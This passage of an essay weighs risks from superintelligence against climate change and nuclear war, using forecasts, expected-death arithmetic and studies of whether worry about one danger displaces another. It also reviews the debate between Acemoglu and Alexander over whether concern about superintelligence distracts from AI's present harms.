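The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI, but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. They expected most people to survive even a terrible nuclear war, but thought an AI that killed a tenth of humanity might well go on to kill the rest. The experts rated AI as the more likely cause of both catastrophe and extinction. But the experts on AI and on nuclear weapons were different people, and people who think a danger is very large are more likely to make a career of studying it. The superforecasters had no such stake, but they had built their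 records on short-term questions, and nobody can check a forecast for 2100.

Suppose now that the measure is the expected number of deaths. Take the superforecasters' figures, a world of 8 billion people, and catastrophes that kill exactly 10 per cent unless they cause extinction. (Subtracting one median from another is only roughly valid, but it is good enough for an illustration.)

- Nuclear weapons: 3.926% × 800 million + 0.074% × 8 billion ≈ 37 million expected deaths.
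- AI: 1.75% × 800 million + 0.38% × 8 billion ≈ 44 million expected deaths.

So AI comes out slightly ahead. If a catastrophe short of extinction kills 20 per cent instead, nuclear weapons lead by 69 million to 58 million. The order changes when the assumed death toll passes about 14 per cent, and nobody can forecast that toll with any confidence. If the measure also includes the people who would never be born after an extinction, AI leads again, this time by a wide margin.

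The tournament's headline results include no comparable figures for climate change. The World Health Organization has estimated that climate change will cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress. That is about 5 million deaths over two decades, and it counts only some of the ways in which warming kills people. Climate change therefore ranks first by certainty of harm, but well below AI by Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe. A critic who says that climate change is "far more urgent" needs to choose a measure and defend it.

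These forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which appeared a month after the tournament ended. The superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI did so in July 2025. That mistake is a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but it doesn't settle whether the estimates of extinction risk were too low, because how fast AI progresses and whether its goals are dangerous are separate questions.

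Later estimates still disagree widely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median researcher put the chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen, because the most extreme emissions looked less likely, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. He thought some developments had raised the risk from AI and others had lowered it. Both the survey and the talk predate the results of 2026.

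How much one more unit of effort achieves depends partly on neglectedness, or how little effort a problem already receives. Suppose that 1,000 people work on preventing nuclear catastrophe and 100 on preventing one from AI, and that a 1 per cent increase in staff cuts either risk by a thousandth of its size. One more person is a 0.1 per cent increase for the nuclear group and lowers its 4 per cent risk by 0.0004 percentage points. The same person is a 1 per cent increase for the AI group and lowers its 2.13 per cent risk by about 0.0021 points, roughly five times as much. If both groups had 1,000 people, the extra person would do almost twice as much good on nuclear weapons. The staff numbers are invented, but the example shows how an extra person can do more good working on the less likely danger when fewer people already work on it.

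The world spends more than a trillion dollars a year on cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, and nothing close to that on making AI safe. But working on a neglected problem is worthwhile only if there is something useful to do. Aaronson said in 2025 that he still stood by a question he used to ask Yudkowsky's circle in 2008, which was what they wanted him to do about it, even supposing they were right. He thought there were now straightforward answers, such as rules on safety and transparency and more research on controlling AI. An extra hour of work on AI could therefore achieve more than it once did, even if AI is now less neglected.

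In the same discussion, Aaronson conceded that Yudkowsky's warnings played a part in the founding of OpenAI by drawing wealthy technologists' attention to advanced AI, and may have hastened what Yudkowsky feared. If so, alarm about superintelligence can do harm even if it takes no concern away from climate change.

### Will superintelligence arrive before the worst of climate change?

Some people who take both dangers seriously argue that AI deserves priority because it will come first. The worst climate scenarios involve tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change sustains itself. If enough fresh water from Greenland's melting ice enters the Atlantic, the current that carries warmth to northern Europe could collapse. If enough of the Amazon forest disappears, less rain may fall on what remains, and it could dry out into grassland. Even estimates that put the Atlantic current's failure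 early don't have it beginning until the late 2030s, and both changes would take decades to complete. A median forecast on the website Metaculus, from before the release of GPT-6, put the first general AI in 2033. Forecasters meant a system that could pass for human in a two-hour interrogation and assemble a model car. Such a system would fall short of superintelligence but might lead to it quickly.

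The argument is right that superintelligence may transform the world before the Atlantic current fails. But it compares the dates of the harms, and the decision about what to do now depends on the last date for preventing them. Carbon dioxide emitted this year will still be warming the planet in a century. An ice sheet can pass the point of no return before the sea has risen enough for anyone in a coastal city to notice.

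The forecast for AI also covers a wide range of dates. The same Metaculus forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that general AI would arrive before 2028 and the same chance that it would arrive after 2045. If it arrives that late, the Atlantic current might be failing before general AI exists. Governments might also slow AI down, as Aaronson and others want them to. And climate change could do great damage without reaching a tipping point, since heatwaves and failed harvests could set off a conflict between major powers much sooner. The argument doesn't apply to nuclear war, which could happen before either of the others.

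### Would safe superintelligence solve the other problems?

A related argument is that making superintelligence safe would also largely solve the problems of climate change and nuclear war. A machine far more capable than any human scientist could design cheaper clean energy and better ways to remove carbon from the air, and perhaps help rival states verify compliance with their agreements. Aaronson thought AI at least as likely to save humanity as to destroy it. If the argument is right, work on AI safety helps with all three problems, unlike work on solar panels, which helps only with climate change.

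The argument's weak point is its assumption that the world mainly lacks inventions. Pinker recommends carbon pricing, nuclear power and research into new technologies for climate change, and Aaronson agrees with all of these. He was pessimistic in 2018 because governments had failed for 40 years to act together on remedies they already had. Superintelligence could help by making clean energy so cheap that even selfish governments would choose it, but it could also add to emissions by making people richer, since they would probably fly more and eat more meat. The lack of a technological alternative was not why countries built nuclear arsenals, either. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence might even be tempted to attack first.

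People may also put off acting because they expect AI to solve these problems. If governments delay cutting emissions because they expect AI to remove the carbon later, and AI arrives late or turns out to be unsafe, they will have lost years. Even if AI arrived on time, it could not bring back the people who died in the meantime. A nuclear war could also destroy the laboratories and institutions that would have to make superintelligence safe, so even someone who expects AI to solve everything else has a strong reason to worry about nuclear war first.

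## The COVID-19 pandemic and worry about climate change

The ranking of the dangers matters to the critic's argument only if worrying about one makes people worry less about another. The best test of this so far is a natural experiment, the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed people's lives abruptly and for reasons unrelated to what they thought about the climate. At the start of 2020 hardly anyone outside China worried about a coronavirus, and by April it dominated the news almost everywhere. If people have a fixed supply of worry, their worry about climate change should have fallen that spring.

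### Where the finite pool of worry came from

The hypothesis was already familiar by then, but the evidence for it was thin. The Association for Psychological Science credits the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer with coining the phrase "finite pool of worry" in 1991. Their experiments, however, were about how people prefer to time emotional events. They asked people whether they would rather have two events, such as two losses, close together or spread out over time. People generally preferred to spread them out, and Linville and Fischer explained this by proposing that emotional resources are limited but renewable. This theory is about coping with events, and because the resources are renewable, it doesn't obviously imply a fixed pool of worry.

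Elke Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, cited Linville and Fischer for the claim that concern about other risks falls as worry about one rises. She was trying to explain why global warming did not frighten people more. She thought vivid images might help but could also reduce people's concern about other dangers. This idea, the finite pool of worry, was therefore first used in climate research as a reason for caution about climate alarm, much as critics now use it against alarm about superintelligence.

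Weber's main evidence came from *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004), a study in which farmers in the Argentine Pampas planned a season's crops on paper. The farmers then received a forecast of La Niña, a Pacific weather pattern that meant poor growing conditions for them, and planned the season again. Each time, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about the weather and climate, politics, the cost of supplies and the price of crops. After the forecast they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. Within each round, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with a correlation of about −0.5.

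This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. All the farmers saw a forecast, so their worry about politics might have dropped the second time anyway. Weber reports a fall in only one of the three other worries. Most of the farmers also kept to their usual crop rotation, so the change in worry had little effect on what they planted. In a much larger survey, Randle and Eckersley later found a positive correlation between worries.

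Weber's other examples were national trends. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, she attributed a dip in American concern about the climate in 2001 to the September 11 attacks, and another in 2008 to the financial crisis. "We only have so much attention and worry to go around," she said, treating attention and worry as a single supply.

### The 2008 recession

Researchers disagree about the cause of the second dip. Benegal (2018), in *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions*, found that Americans were more likely to deny human-caused climate change if they felt economically insecure or if local unemployment had risen. This was true of both Democrats and Republicans. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication studied 1,043 people and found no link between local economic decline and their beliefs about the climate or support for climate policies.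 According to NCEL, a network of American state legislators who work on environmental issues, the Yale researchers instead found that people's beliefs between 2008 and 2011 changed in line with the environmental voting record of their representative in Congress. On this account, the recession happened to coincide with a change in what politicians were telling their supporters.

Even if Benegal is right about unemployment, the reason may be something other than a limit on how much people can worry. He measured whether people believed in human-caused climate change, and someone who is afraid of losing a job at a coal-fired power station has a motive to doubt it, because solving the problem would close the station. Fear of superintelligence doesn't give people that motive.

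### Worry and attention in six cities

The pandemic was a better test because it arrived suddenly and hit different places at different times. Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, used it to test the finite pool of worry and the finite pool of attention separately. An early version of the study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), describes data collected every day from December 2019 to August 2020 in Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York. The team had about 15,000 survey responses from these cities, 17.6 million tweets and other social media posts, and 82,000 news articles. They also surveyed about 5,000 people across the United States in April 2020.

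Respondents reported how much they worried about each threat. They also reported how much they thought about it and discussed it, which the researchers used as measures of attention. The researchers searched posts and articles for keywords on each threat. They chose some keywords themselves and got the others from software that finds related words.

The main analysis was a regression, which in simplified form is

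Y = β₀ + β₁ log(cases) + controls + error

Here Y is one person's answer, and the controls are income, age, sex, education, political ideology, city and date. The coefficient β₁ is the change in the answer that goes with a rise of one unit in the logarithm of daily COVID-19 cases, which is roughly a 2.7-fold rise in cases. The supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* gives these coefficients:

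| Threat | Worry | Discussion | Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.004* | −0.01 |
| Terrorism | +0.001* | −0.01* | −0.02 |

*Not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.*

As COVID-19 cases rose, people thought less about climate change and terrorism but did not worry less about either. Sisco and colleagues say that worry about both went up, but the coefficient on cases is practically zero for terrorism, so it is safer to say that worry about terrorism held steady.

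The effects on worry and thought about climate change are real but tiny. A thousandfold rise in cases, about 6.9 units on the natural-log scale, was associated with about 0.4 points more worry about the economy, but only 0.07 points more worry about climate change and 0.07 points less thought about it. The result is good evidence against a large fall in worry about climate change, but poor evidence for a meaningful rise.

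The regression also controlled for date, and worry about climate change fell by about 0.001 points a day, whatever the number of cases. Allowing for rounding, that is a fall of between 0.1 and 0.4 points over the whole period, which is more than the rise that went with cases. Worry about terrorism fell at a similar rate, while worry about jobs and the economy did not. Perhaps the pandemic slowly used up people's worry in a way that did not follow the daily case count, or perhaps the decline had nothing to do with the pandemic. The regression can't show which explanation is right.

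Attention was easier to see in the tweets and articles. In weeks with more posts about COVID-19, there were fewer about climate change and terrorism but more about the economy and unemployment. News coverage followed the same pattern. The pandemic therefore did not draw attention away from every other subject, presumably because a story about lockdowns is also a story about lost jobs.

Sisco and colleagues conclude in the published article that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Their team included the psychologist who popularized the idea of a finite pool of worry.

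### Britain, Norway and the rest of Europe

Surveying the same people before and during the pandemic avoids having to separate the effect of COVID-19 cases from the effect of time. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 people in Britain in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. Of four ratings of the seriousness of climate change, three did not change significantly, and the fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it.

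When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent of respondents chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19. For the United Kingdom, the two were almost level, with 42 per cent choosing climate change and 43 per cent COVID-19.

Meanwhile, attention to climate change fell on Twitter. Evensen and colleagues searched almost 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by 56 per cent, from 0.145 per cent in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 per cent in the months after. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5 per cent of tweets, so if they had displaced all others evenly, climate tweets would have fallen by only about 1.5 per cent. Many people tweeted about the pandemic without using the word "covid", but even ten times as many pandemic tweets would account for a fall of only about 15 per cent.

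So climate change lost far more than its proportional share. People who had tweeted about it may have been especially likely to switch to the virus. But there was also less to tweet about, because school strikers had to stay at home and the United Nations postponed its 2020 climate conference by a year. A pandemic can reduce attention to climate change by disrupting the events that attract it, but alarm about superintelligence doesn't disrupt those events.

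Other events might have hidden a loss of worry in the British survey. The 14 months between the two rounds included Extinction Rebellion's protests, the school strikes and the Australian wildfires, which could have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, since only about 3 per cent of respondents had taken part in either protest movement or had a family member who did, and hearing about such events did not predict a change in how serious respondents thought climate change was. They also asked about seriousness, which is closer to a judgement than to a feeling, so respondents could have worried less about climate change while still judging it just as serious.

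Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, list conflicting results from elsewhere. Gregersen and colleagues found a small decrease in concern about climate change in Norway during the pandemic, while Stefkovics and colleagues found an increase across several European countries. Smirnov and Hsieh found that people discussed climate change less on social media as COVID-19 cases rose. Błaszczyk and Dyczek count this as support for the finite pool of worry, but the number of posts measures attention rather than worry. Some of the disagreement in this literature comes from treating the two as the same. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of research on young people's mental health, also cites falls in online discussion and in attention to climate media as evidence that people's capacity for worry is limited, though it cites a fall in worry itself too and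 calls the evidence mixed.

The Norwegian result does concern worry, and it is a reason not to rule out displacement. But the decrease was small, and it came during the largest shock to daily life in decades. Worldwide, concern about climate change appears to have held steady through the pandemic. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Most people around the world are worried about climate change* reports that more than two-thirds of people saw climate change as a threat in 2019, and that the share was similar in 2021 and 2023.

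### Why worry might spread

In the American survey of April 2020, people who scored one point higher on worry about COVID-19 scored about half a point higher on worry about climate change, after allowing for party, ideology, age and other characteristics. This link is much stronger than the one with case numbers, but harder to interpret.

One possibility is that fear of the virus put people into a generally anxious state, which then coloured how they felt about everything else. In that case all their worries should have risen. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* gives the increases that went with one more point of worry about COVID-19:

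- Climate change: 0.49 points
- The economy: 0.17 points
- Immigration: 0.07 points
- Illegal immigration: 0.01 points, which is not distinguishable from zero

General anxiety can't easily explain such large differences. It is also odd that the figure for the economy is so much lower than the one for the climate, since the pandemic was visibly damaging the economy. Perhaps nearly everyone was already worried about the economy by April, which would leave little variation for worry about the virus to predict.

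People may instead worry about climate change because the pandemic reminds them of it. Both are global, both involve scientists' warnings, and in both one person's behaviour can harm strangers. *Credible Threat* (2020) found that people saw the two risks as similar in many ways. Sisco and colleagues found that this perceived similarity accounted for only part of the link between the two worries.

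The rest may arise because some people tend to worry about both. People who trust scientists were more likely to fear the virus in April 2020 and more likely to fear climate change years earlier. Questions about party and ideology capture only part of this outlook. But two findings suggest that outlook is not the whole explanation. Sisco and colleagues found that people who had become more worried about COVID-19 also reported more worry about the climate. Americans who had worse experiences of the pandemic also worried more about the climate, by 0.13 points for each point on an index of such experiences. Bad experiences depend less on a person's opinions than worry does, although they still depend on where people live and what work they do.

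These results fit Pinker's claim about imagination, under which a new worry adds to the old ones, better than his claim about a budget.

### War and support for climate policy

The war in Ukraine let researchers test the hypothesis on a threat even more immediate than the virus. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology interviewed 2,014 Ukrainians by telephone in September and October 2023, and Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed the answers. Slightly more than half said that the war had changed their lives completely, the highest point on an 11-point scale. Of these, 56 per cent were worried or very worried about suffering bad weather linked to climate change within three years, compared with 44 per cent of those who placed the war's impact in the lower half of the scale. After adjustment for age, sex and region, the odds of high rather than low concern were about 2.4 times as great in the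 most affected group as in the least affected. Those who reported a substantial but less than complete change did not differ clearly from the least affected.

If the war had used up people's worry, those it hit hardest should have worried least about the weather. But there was no pre-war survey for comparison, and some people tend to choose extreme answers on any scale. A family with a damaged roof and no reliable heating also has good reason to fear a storm, because the war has made the weather more dangerous to them. This is different from fear spreading between unrelated threats.

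Experiments have produced mixed results on whether other crises reduce support for climate policy. Genschel and colleagues, whose work Błaszczyk and Dyczek summarise, found that Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than people who read only about the climate. Part of that gap may exist because reading only about the climate raised support, rather than because reading about another crisis lowered it. Rinscheid and Koos found in an experiment in Germany that the war in Ukraine did not make people less willing to support climate action.

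Sisco and colleagues found that during the pandemic, people in China, Italy and the United States who worried more about COVID-19 were also more supportive of four climate policies, including a carbon tax and more money for renewable energy research. The association was strongest in the United States. Like the association between worry about COVID-19 and worry about climate change, it may partly reflect general trust in science and government, so Genschel's experiments deserve more weight on whether a rival threat can reduce support for climate policies.

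### From a virus to superintelligence

The pandemic, which killed people's relatives and closed their children's schools, was a much stronger stimulus than any warning about superintelligence has been. If worry about climate change mostly persisted through that, an open letter or a bestselling book about AI seems unlikely to displace it. This counts heavily against premise 1 as a claim about worry, even if the small decrease in Norway was real.

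A critic could answer that COVID-19 was the wrong kind of threat, because Premise 1 is about future catastrophes and the virus was a present one. People might be able to worry about a present emergency and a future disaster at the same time, but not about two future disasters. Most people know about climate change and superintelligence mainly through experts' warnings, so these two dangers could compete with each other more directly than either does with an illness. The pandemic studies can't rule this out. A closer test would introduce AI itself as the new threat. Experiments at the University of Zurich later did this, although the rival concern they examined was AI's present harms.

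Alarm about AI would not necessarily raise concern about the climate either. If worry spread from the virus to the climate because the two seemed alike, it might not spread from AI, which people see as a problem with computers.

The studies help even less with nuclear war. Sisco and colleagues tracked climate change, air pollution, the economy, immigration, unemployment and terrorism, but not nuclear weapons. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, at least in Britain, and that this may be why the pandemic did not push it out. If so, the pool could still be finite, and less established worries could lose their place in it. Nuclear war might be one of these, because many people had hardly thought about it since the 1980s.

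The pandemic drew attention away from climate change, which supports the critic, but superintelligence could not draw away as much. COVID-19 dominated the news for months and stopped much of the activity that climate reporters cover. News about AI doesn't stop climate conferences or protests, and competes with them only for space and readers' time. It may last much longer, though. The British respondents had been hearing less about the climate for only a few months when they gave it the same ratings as before, and several years of reduced attention might eventually weaken worry as well.

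## The dispute over Daron Acemoglu's article, 2021

In the summer of 2021, after the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published an opinion article in *The Washington Post*, writers on AI argued over why critics so often tell people to stop worrying about superintelligence before they turn to something else. The habit is puzzling if worry about one danger doesn't usually push out worry about another. The writers were discussing AI's present and future harms, but their explanations of when two causes compete also apply to climate change and nuclear war.

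Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, named several eminent people who had warned about superintelligence, including Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell. He told readers to be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He wrote that AI had progressed almost entirely at narrow tasks and was nowhere near true reasoning, but was already doing harm. He wrote most about job losses, and also described how the Chinese state used AI to watch the Uyghurs. A summary by MIT News also mentions harm to criminal justice and democratic debate. Acemoglu wanted society and government to oversee the technology, and urged people to recognise its present harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

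Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* His main objection was that present harm is not evidence against worse harm later. Climate change already contributes to wildfires, and nobody infers from this that it can't cause famine by 2100. A reader, Eugene Norman, objected that the wildfires and the famine would come from the same process, whereas narrow AI might never lead to superintelligence. Alexander answered in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that learning programs were steadily becoming more general, citing one that had mastered Go and then became the world's best chess player within a day.

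Later events have supported Alexander on this point. In August 2026 Acemoglu said that anyone who still thinks AI is a "stochastic parrot" that produces plausible words without understanding has their head in the sand (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). He also praised AI's mathematical proofs. But he still wanted to redirect AI towards helping workers, and two months earlier he had told Fortune (2026) that he doubted AI was close to matching people's general intelligence.

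Alexander also questioned the evidence on jobs. Acemoglu had cited a paper he co-wrote, which found that workplaces exposed to AI hired fewer people for non-AI positions but found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) conceded that there was no conclusive evidence that AI's costs were imminent or substantial, but argued for understanding them before they became hard to reverse. This is a good reason to study any danger early, including superintelligence.

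Acemoglu later made a stronger argument in an essay that the Oman Observer printed as *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024). If superintelligence arrives in 2040, he argues, AI will already be extremely powerful in 2039, and some company or government will control it. A company in that position could destroy democracy on purpose, or by accident while enriching itself, and research on giving machines the right values would not stop it. This is a good reason to regulate the companies whatever one thinks of superintelligence. It doesn't show that superintelligence deserves less attention, because a world that got safely through 2039 would still face superintelligence in 2040. In a milder version of the point, quoted by MIT News, Acemoglu calls AI one of the gravest threats humanity has ever faced, though "not only (or even mainly)" because superintelligent machines might rule over us.

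### Do other causes compete in this way?

In the passages that Alexander quoted from the *Post* article, Acemoglu doesn't mention a limit on attention. Some of Alexander's readers argued on Acemoglu's behalf that if the public has limited interest in AI, attention to superintelligence may leave too little for unemployment. Alexander responded in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* by inventing arguments of the same form about other causes.

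Alexander considered the argument that people should worry about police who fake evidence instead of police brutality. He thought this sounded wrong because people who learn of one abuse are more willing to believe in the other, so the two causes help each other. He also considered the argument that people should worry about new variants of COVID-19 in poor countries instead of Republican obstruction in Congress. He thought this sounded wrong because the problems have so little to do with each other, even though a newspaper column about Congress takes space from one about the virus.

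The closest match to Acemoglu's argument was that people should worry about smaller current conflicts, such as the civil war in Ethiopia, instead of nuclear war. Both arguments compare a vast possible catastrophe with a lesser one that is already killing people. Alexander considered the argument about war plausible in theory but thought nobody would ever make it.

Alexander then tried to make Acemoglu's argument work using a model of substitutes and complements. Closely related concerns are more likely to be one or the other, but it is hard to know which. Unrelated concerns barely affect each other, just as nobody thinks of vineyards and space programmes as competitors, though both use land and labour. Alexander concluded sarcastically that, for Acemoglu to be right, near-term and long-term AI risk would have to be the only two substitutes "in the entire intellectual universe".

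Alexander had already argued that work on current AI problems and work on superintelligence were complements. Research that explains how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions may later help people detect whether a more powerful system is hiding its goals. He also suspected that Acemoglu had mentioned superintelligence mainly to attract readers. If so, fear of superintelligence was drawing attention to unemployment. Acemoglu has also used the response to climate change as an analogy for redirecting AI, according to a reply to him in Boston Review.

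Even if nobody makes such arguments, that is only weak evidence that causes don't compete. Alexander himself suggests that campaigners may have a gentleman's agreement to promote their own causes and leave the choice to donors. Two charities that apply for the same grant are competing for it even if neither says so.

Several readers of Astral Codex Ten also remembered such arguments from early 2020, when commentators told the public to worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus. Another reader had marched with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a teenager, believing there was at least a 50 per cent chance of a nuclear war in Europe. Having survived, this reader now put the risk at almost zero and thought it reasonable to worry more about small wars. Someone replied that survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody who had died in a nuclear war could report it.

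A further comment helps to explain why Alexander's examples sound odd. People are much more willing to accept that a different method would achieve what they already want than that they should give up what they want for something else.

### Where the money would go

Alexander found the argument more sensible when applied to money. A charity for disabled people may have to choose between research into cures and practical help for people now. But he denied that AI research had a shared budget of this kind. Money for work on superintelligence came from people like Elon Musk and from organisations like the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risks. If the fund gave up on AI, he wrote, the money would probably go to work on nuclear war, pandemics or other existential risks, and none would go to Acemoglu's cause.

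Alexander's argument about the fund's second choice is a good reply to Acemoglu, but it also supports a critic who cares about nuclear war. If Alexander is right, superintelligence and nuclear war compete for the fund's grants, and persuading it to drop superintelligence would free money for work on nuclear war. A critic who cares about the climate could expect to gain less. However, Alexander was only guessing what donors would do.

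### Rival spokespeople

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed in 2023 that competition for attention could not explain the quarrel. He argued that if headlines about police incompetence attract readers, newspapers will probably run more stories about police corruption, at the expense of unrelated subjects. He suggested that the quarrel is about status. In his view, a government that acts on the risk of extinction from AI implicitly concedes that people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky were right, which makes the public more likely to believe their other claims. It also reduces the credibility of opponents such as Timnit Gebru, who studies AI's present harms and rejects the warnings of extinction, and their work on biased algorithms may suffer.

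Byrnes's theory explains why some of these arguments sound more natural than others. The people who complain about police incompetence are generally the same people who complain about police corruption, so progress on either problem helps with both. But an American on the left might well say that fighting drug cartels distracts from methadone clinics and reducing poverty, because the people who want to send troops against the cartels are political opponents on almost everything else. Byrnes offered this only as a possible underlying factor, and had no direct evidence of anyone's motives. He also acknowledged that the camps overlap. Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media, is concerned about both present harms and extinction.

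One of Byrnes's readers had a more charitable explanation for why people call superintelligence a distraction. To someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, the reader argued, warning about superintelligence is like warning that demons have possessed the police. If newspapers were full of stories about possessed officers and an interviewer asked a police reformer about demons, the reformer would want to say that demons don't exist but corruption does. Calling the demons a distraction would convey both. If the reformer joined the demon campaign for the publicity and no demons appeared, the case against corruption could suffer too.

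Byrnes answered that reformers who felt the demon-hunters were on their side would be more diplomatic. They might welcome the public's new doubts about the police and steer the conversation towards corruption. He is probably right about the tone, but the reader is also right that people can have good reason to keep their distance from a claim they believe is false. How good that reason is depends on how well founded their belief is, so critics who call superintelligence a distraction because they think it is a fantasy still have to show that it is one.

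Another of Alexander's readers described credibility as a supply of "weirdness points". On this view, campaigners get two or three chances in a generation to convince the public that something out of science fiction is a real danger, and superintelligence uses one of them. That would leave fewer chances for other strange-sounding causes, such as the reader's example of aliens who detect our radio signals. Nuclear weapons and climate change are already familiar, so their campaigners don't need one of these chances.

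### A formal version of the argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument about AI's present harms as having two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies frame those debates around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

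They find little support. Technology executives are influential, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down risks. AI companies also respond to present embarrassments, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that had produced historically inaccurate pictures. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

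Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", but accept that some distraction is possible. Someone concerned about present harms might want companies to remove biased material from their training data, for instance, while someone concerned about extinction might consider this useless. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on existential risk, so a critic may want an independent assessment. The paper's evidence consists largely of single episodes. Newsom's decisions show that politicians can deal with present harms while others talk of extinction, but he might have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

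The four effects mostly concern who sets the agenda for AI policy, and none depends on a limit to worry or attention. Executives who dominate the debate over AI policy don't gain a say in arms control by doing so. Legislation is different, because a bill on future AI could take time from one on carbon emissions. One of Alexander's readers gave debating time in Congress as the extreme case of a fixed supply. More investment in AI could also harm the climate by increasing demand for electricity, but that would be a direct harm, not crowding out.

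### Climate and nuclear campaigners

Alexander's claim that nobody argues this way about other causes is false for climate change. Two years before he made it, Stafford and Jones (2019), in *Viewpoint*, argued that plastic in the oceans was distracting people from climate change and overfishing. They attributed this to plastic's seemingly easy remedies, such as reusable bottles and machines that clean the sea, rather than to a limited supply of worry. In their view, these remedies make plastic a popular cause and let people avoid more radical changes to how they live. They repeated the argument for general readers, calling the threats from plastic relatively minor. Avery-Gomm, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *There is nothing convenient about plastic pollution*, replied that Stafford and Jones had given no evidence that work on plastic was holding back climate work, and that new problems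 should attract additional resources.

Byrnes's theory fits this dispute poorly, because Stafford and Jones were criticising a cause within their own field of marine conservation. They were arguing more about methods, since they thought tackling overconsumption would also reduce plastic. Their argument doesn't apply easily to superintelligence, which has no equivalent of the reusable bottle to make people feel they have done their part.

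In October 2025 Bill Gates published a memo arguing that a "doomsday outlook" had made the climate movement focus too much on near-term emissions, diverting resources from more effective ways to improve life in a warming world, according to PBS's *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions* (2025). Scientists and campaigners answered much as Alexander had answered Acemoglu. Katharine Hayhoe, chief scientist at The Nature Conservancy, said in Axios' *How Bill Gates is reframing the climate change debate* (2025) that climate change is "not a separate bucket" from problems such as poverty and disease. Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Gizmodo that Gates had set up a "false frame". A reply that Skeptical Science reposted as *On the Gates climate memo* agreed with much of the memo but criticized it for creating a needless conflict between good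 causes.

Gates defended himself at Caltech by saying that philanthropic resources are finite. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that he had moved some of his own efforts from preventing climate change to reducing disease and malnutrition. He and his critics could both be right. Warming makes poverty worse, so concern about poverty can lead people to care more about the climate, but Gates can't spend the same dollar on both malaria and clean energy.

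Nuclear campaigners more often describe climate activists as allies. In *For Peace and Planet*, CND calls the two movements "natural allies". In *Climate not nukes*, it says that disarmament would free money for climate action, and it supports school climate strikers. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Climate change and nuclear weapons* also quotes a call for partnership, but the article it links to says that only one of the two threats "is getting the attention it deserves". That complaint is the closest these groups come to Acemoglu's argument, and it is a call for more concern about nuclear weapons, with no suggestion that anyone should worry less about the climate.

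The climate and nuclear movements rarely work together. The climate scientist Alan Robock, who studies how smoke from a nuclear war would block sunlight and cause famine, told The Nation (2025) that he knew of no efforts by climate and nuclear groups to cooperate. ZNetwork lists the Union of Concerned Scientists and Physicians for Social Responsibility among the few sizeable American groups that do significant work on both issues. If even this physical link between the dangers has produced so little cooperation, a general interest in humanity's survival probably won't lead either movement to ally with people who warn about AI.

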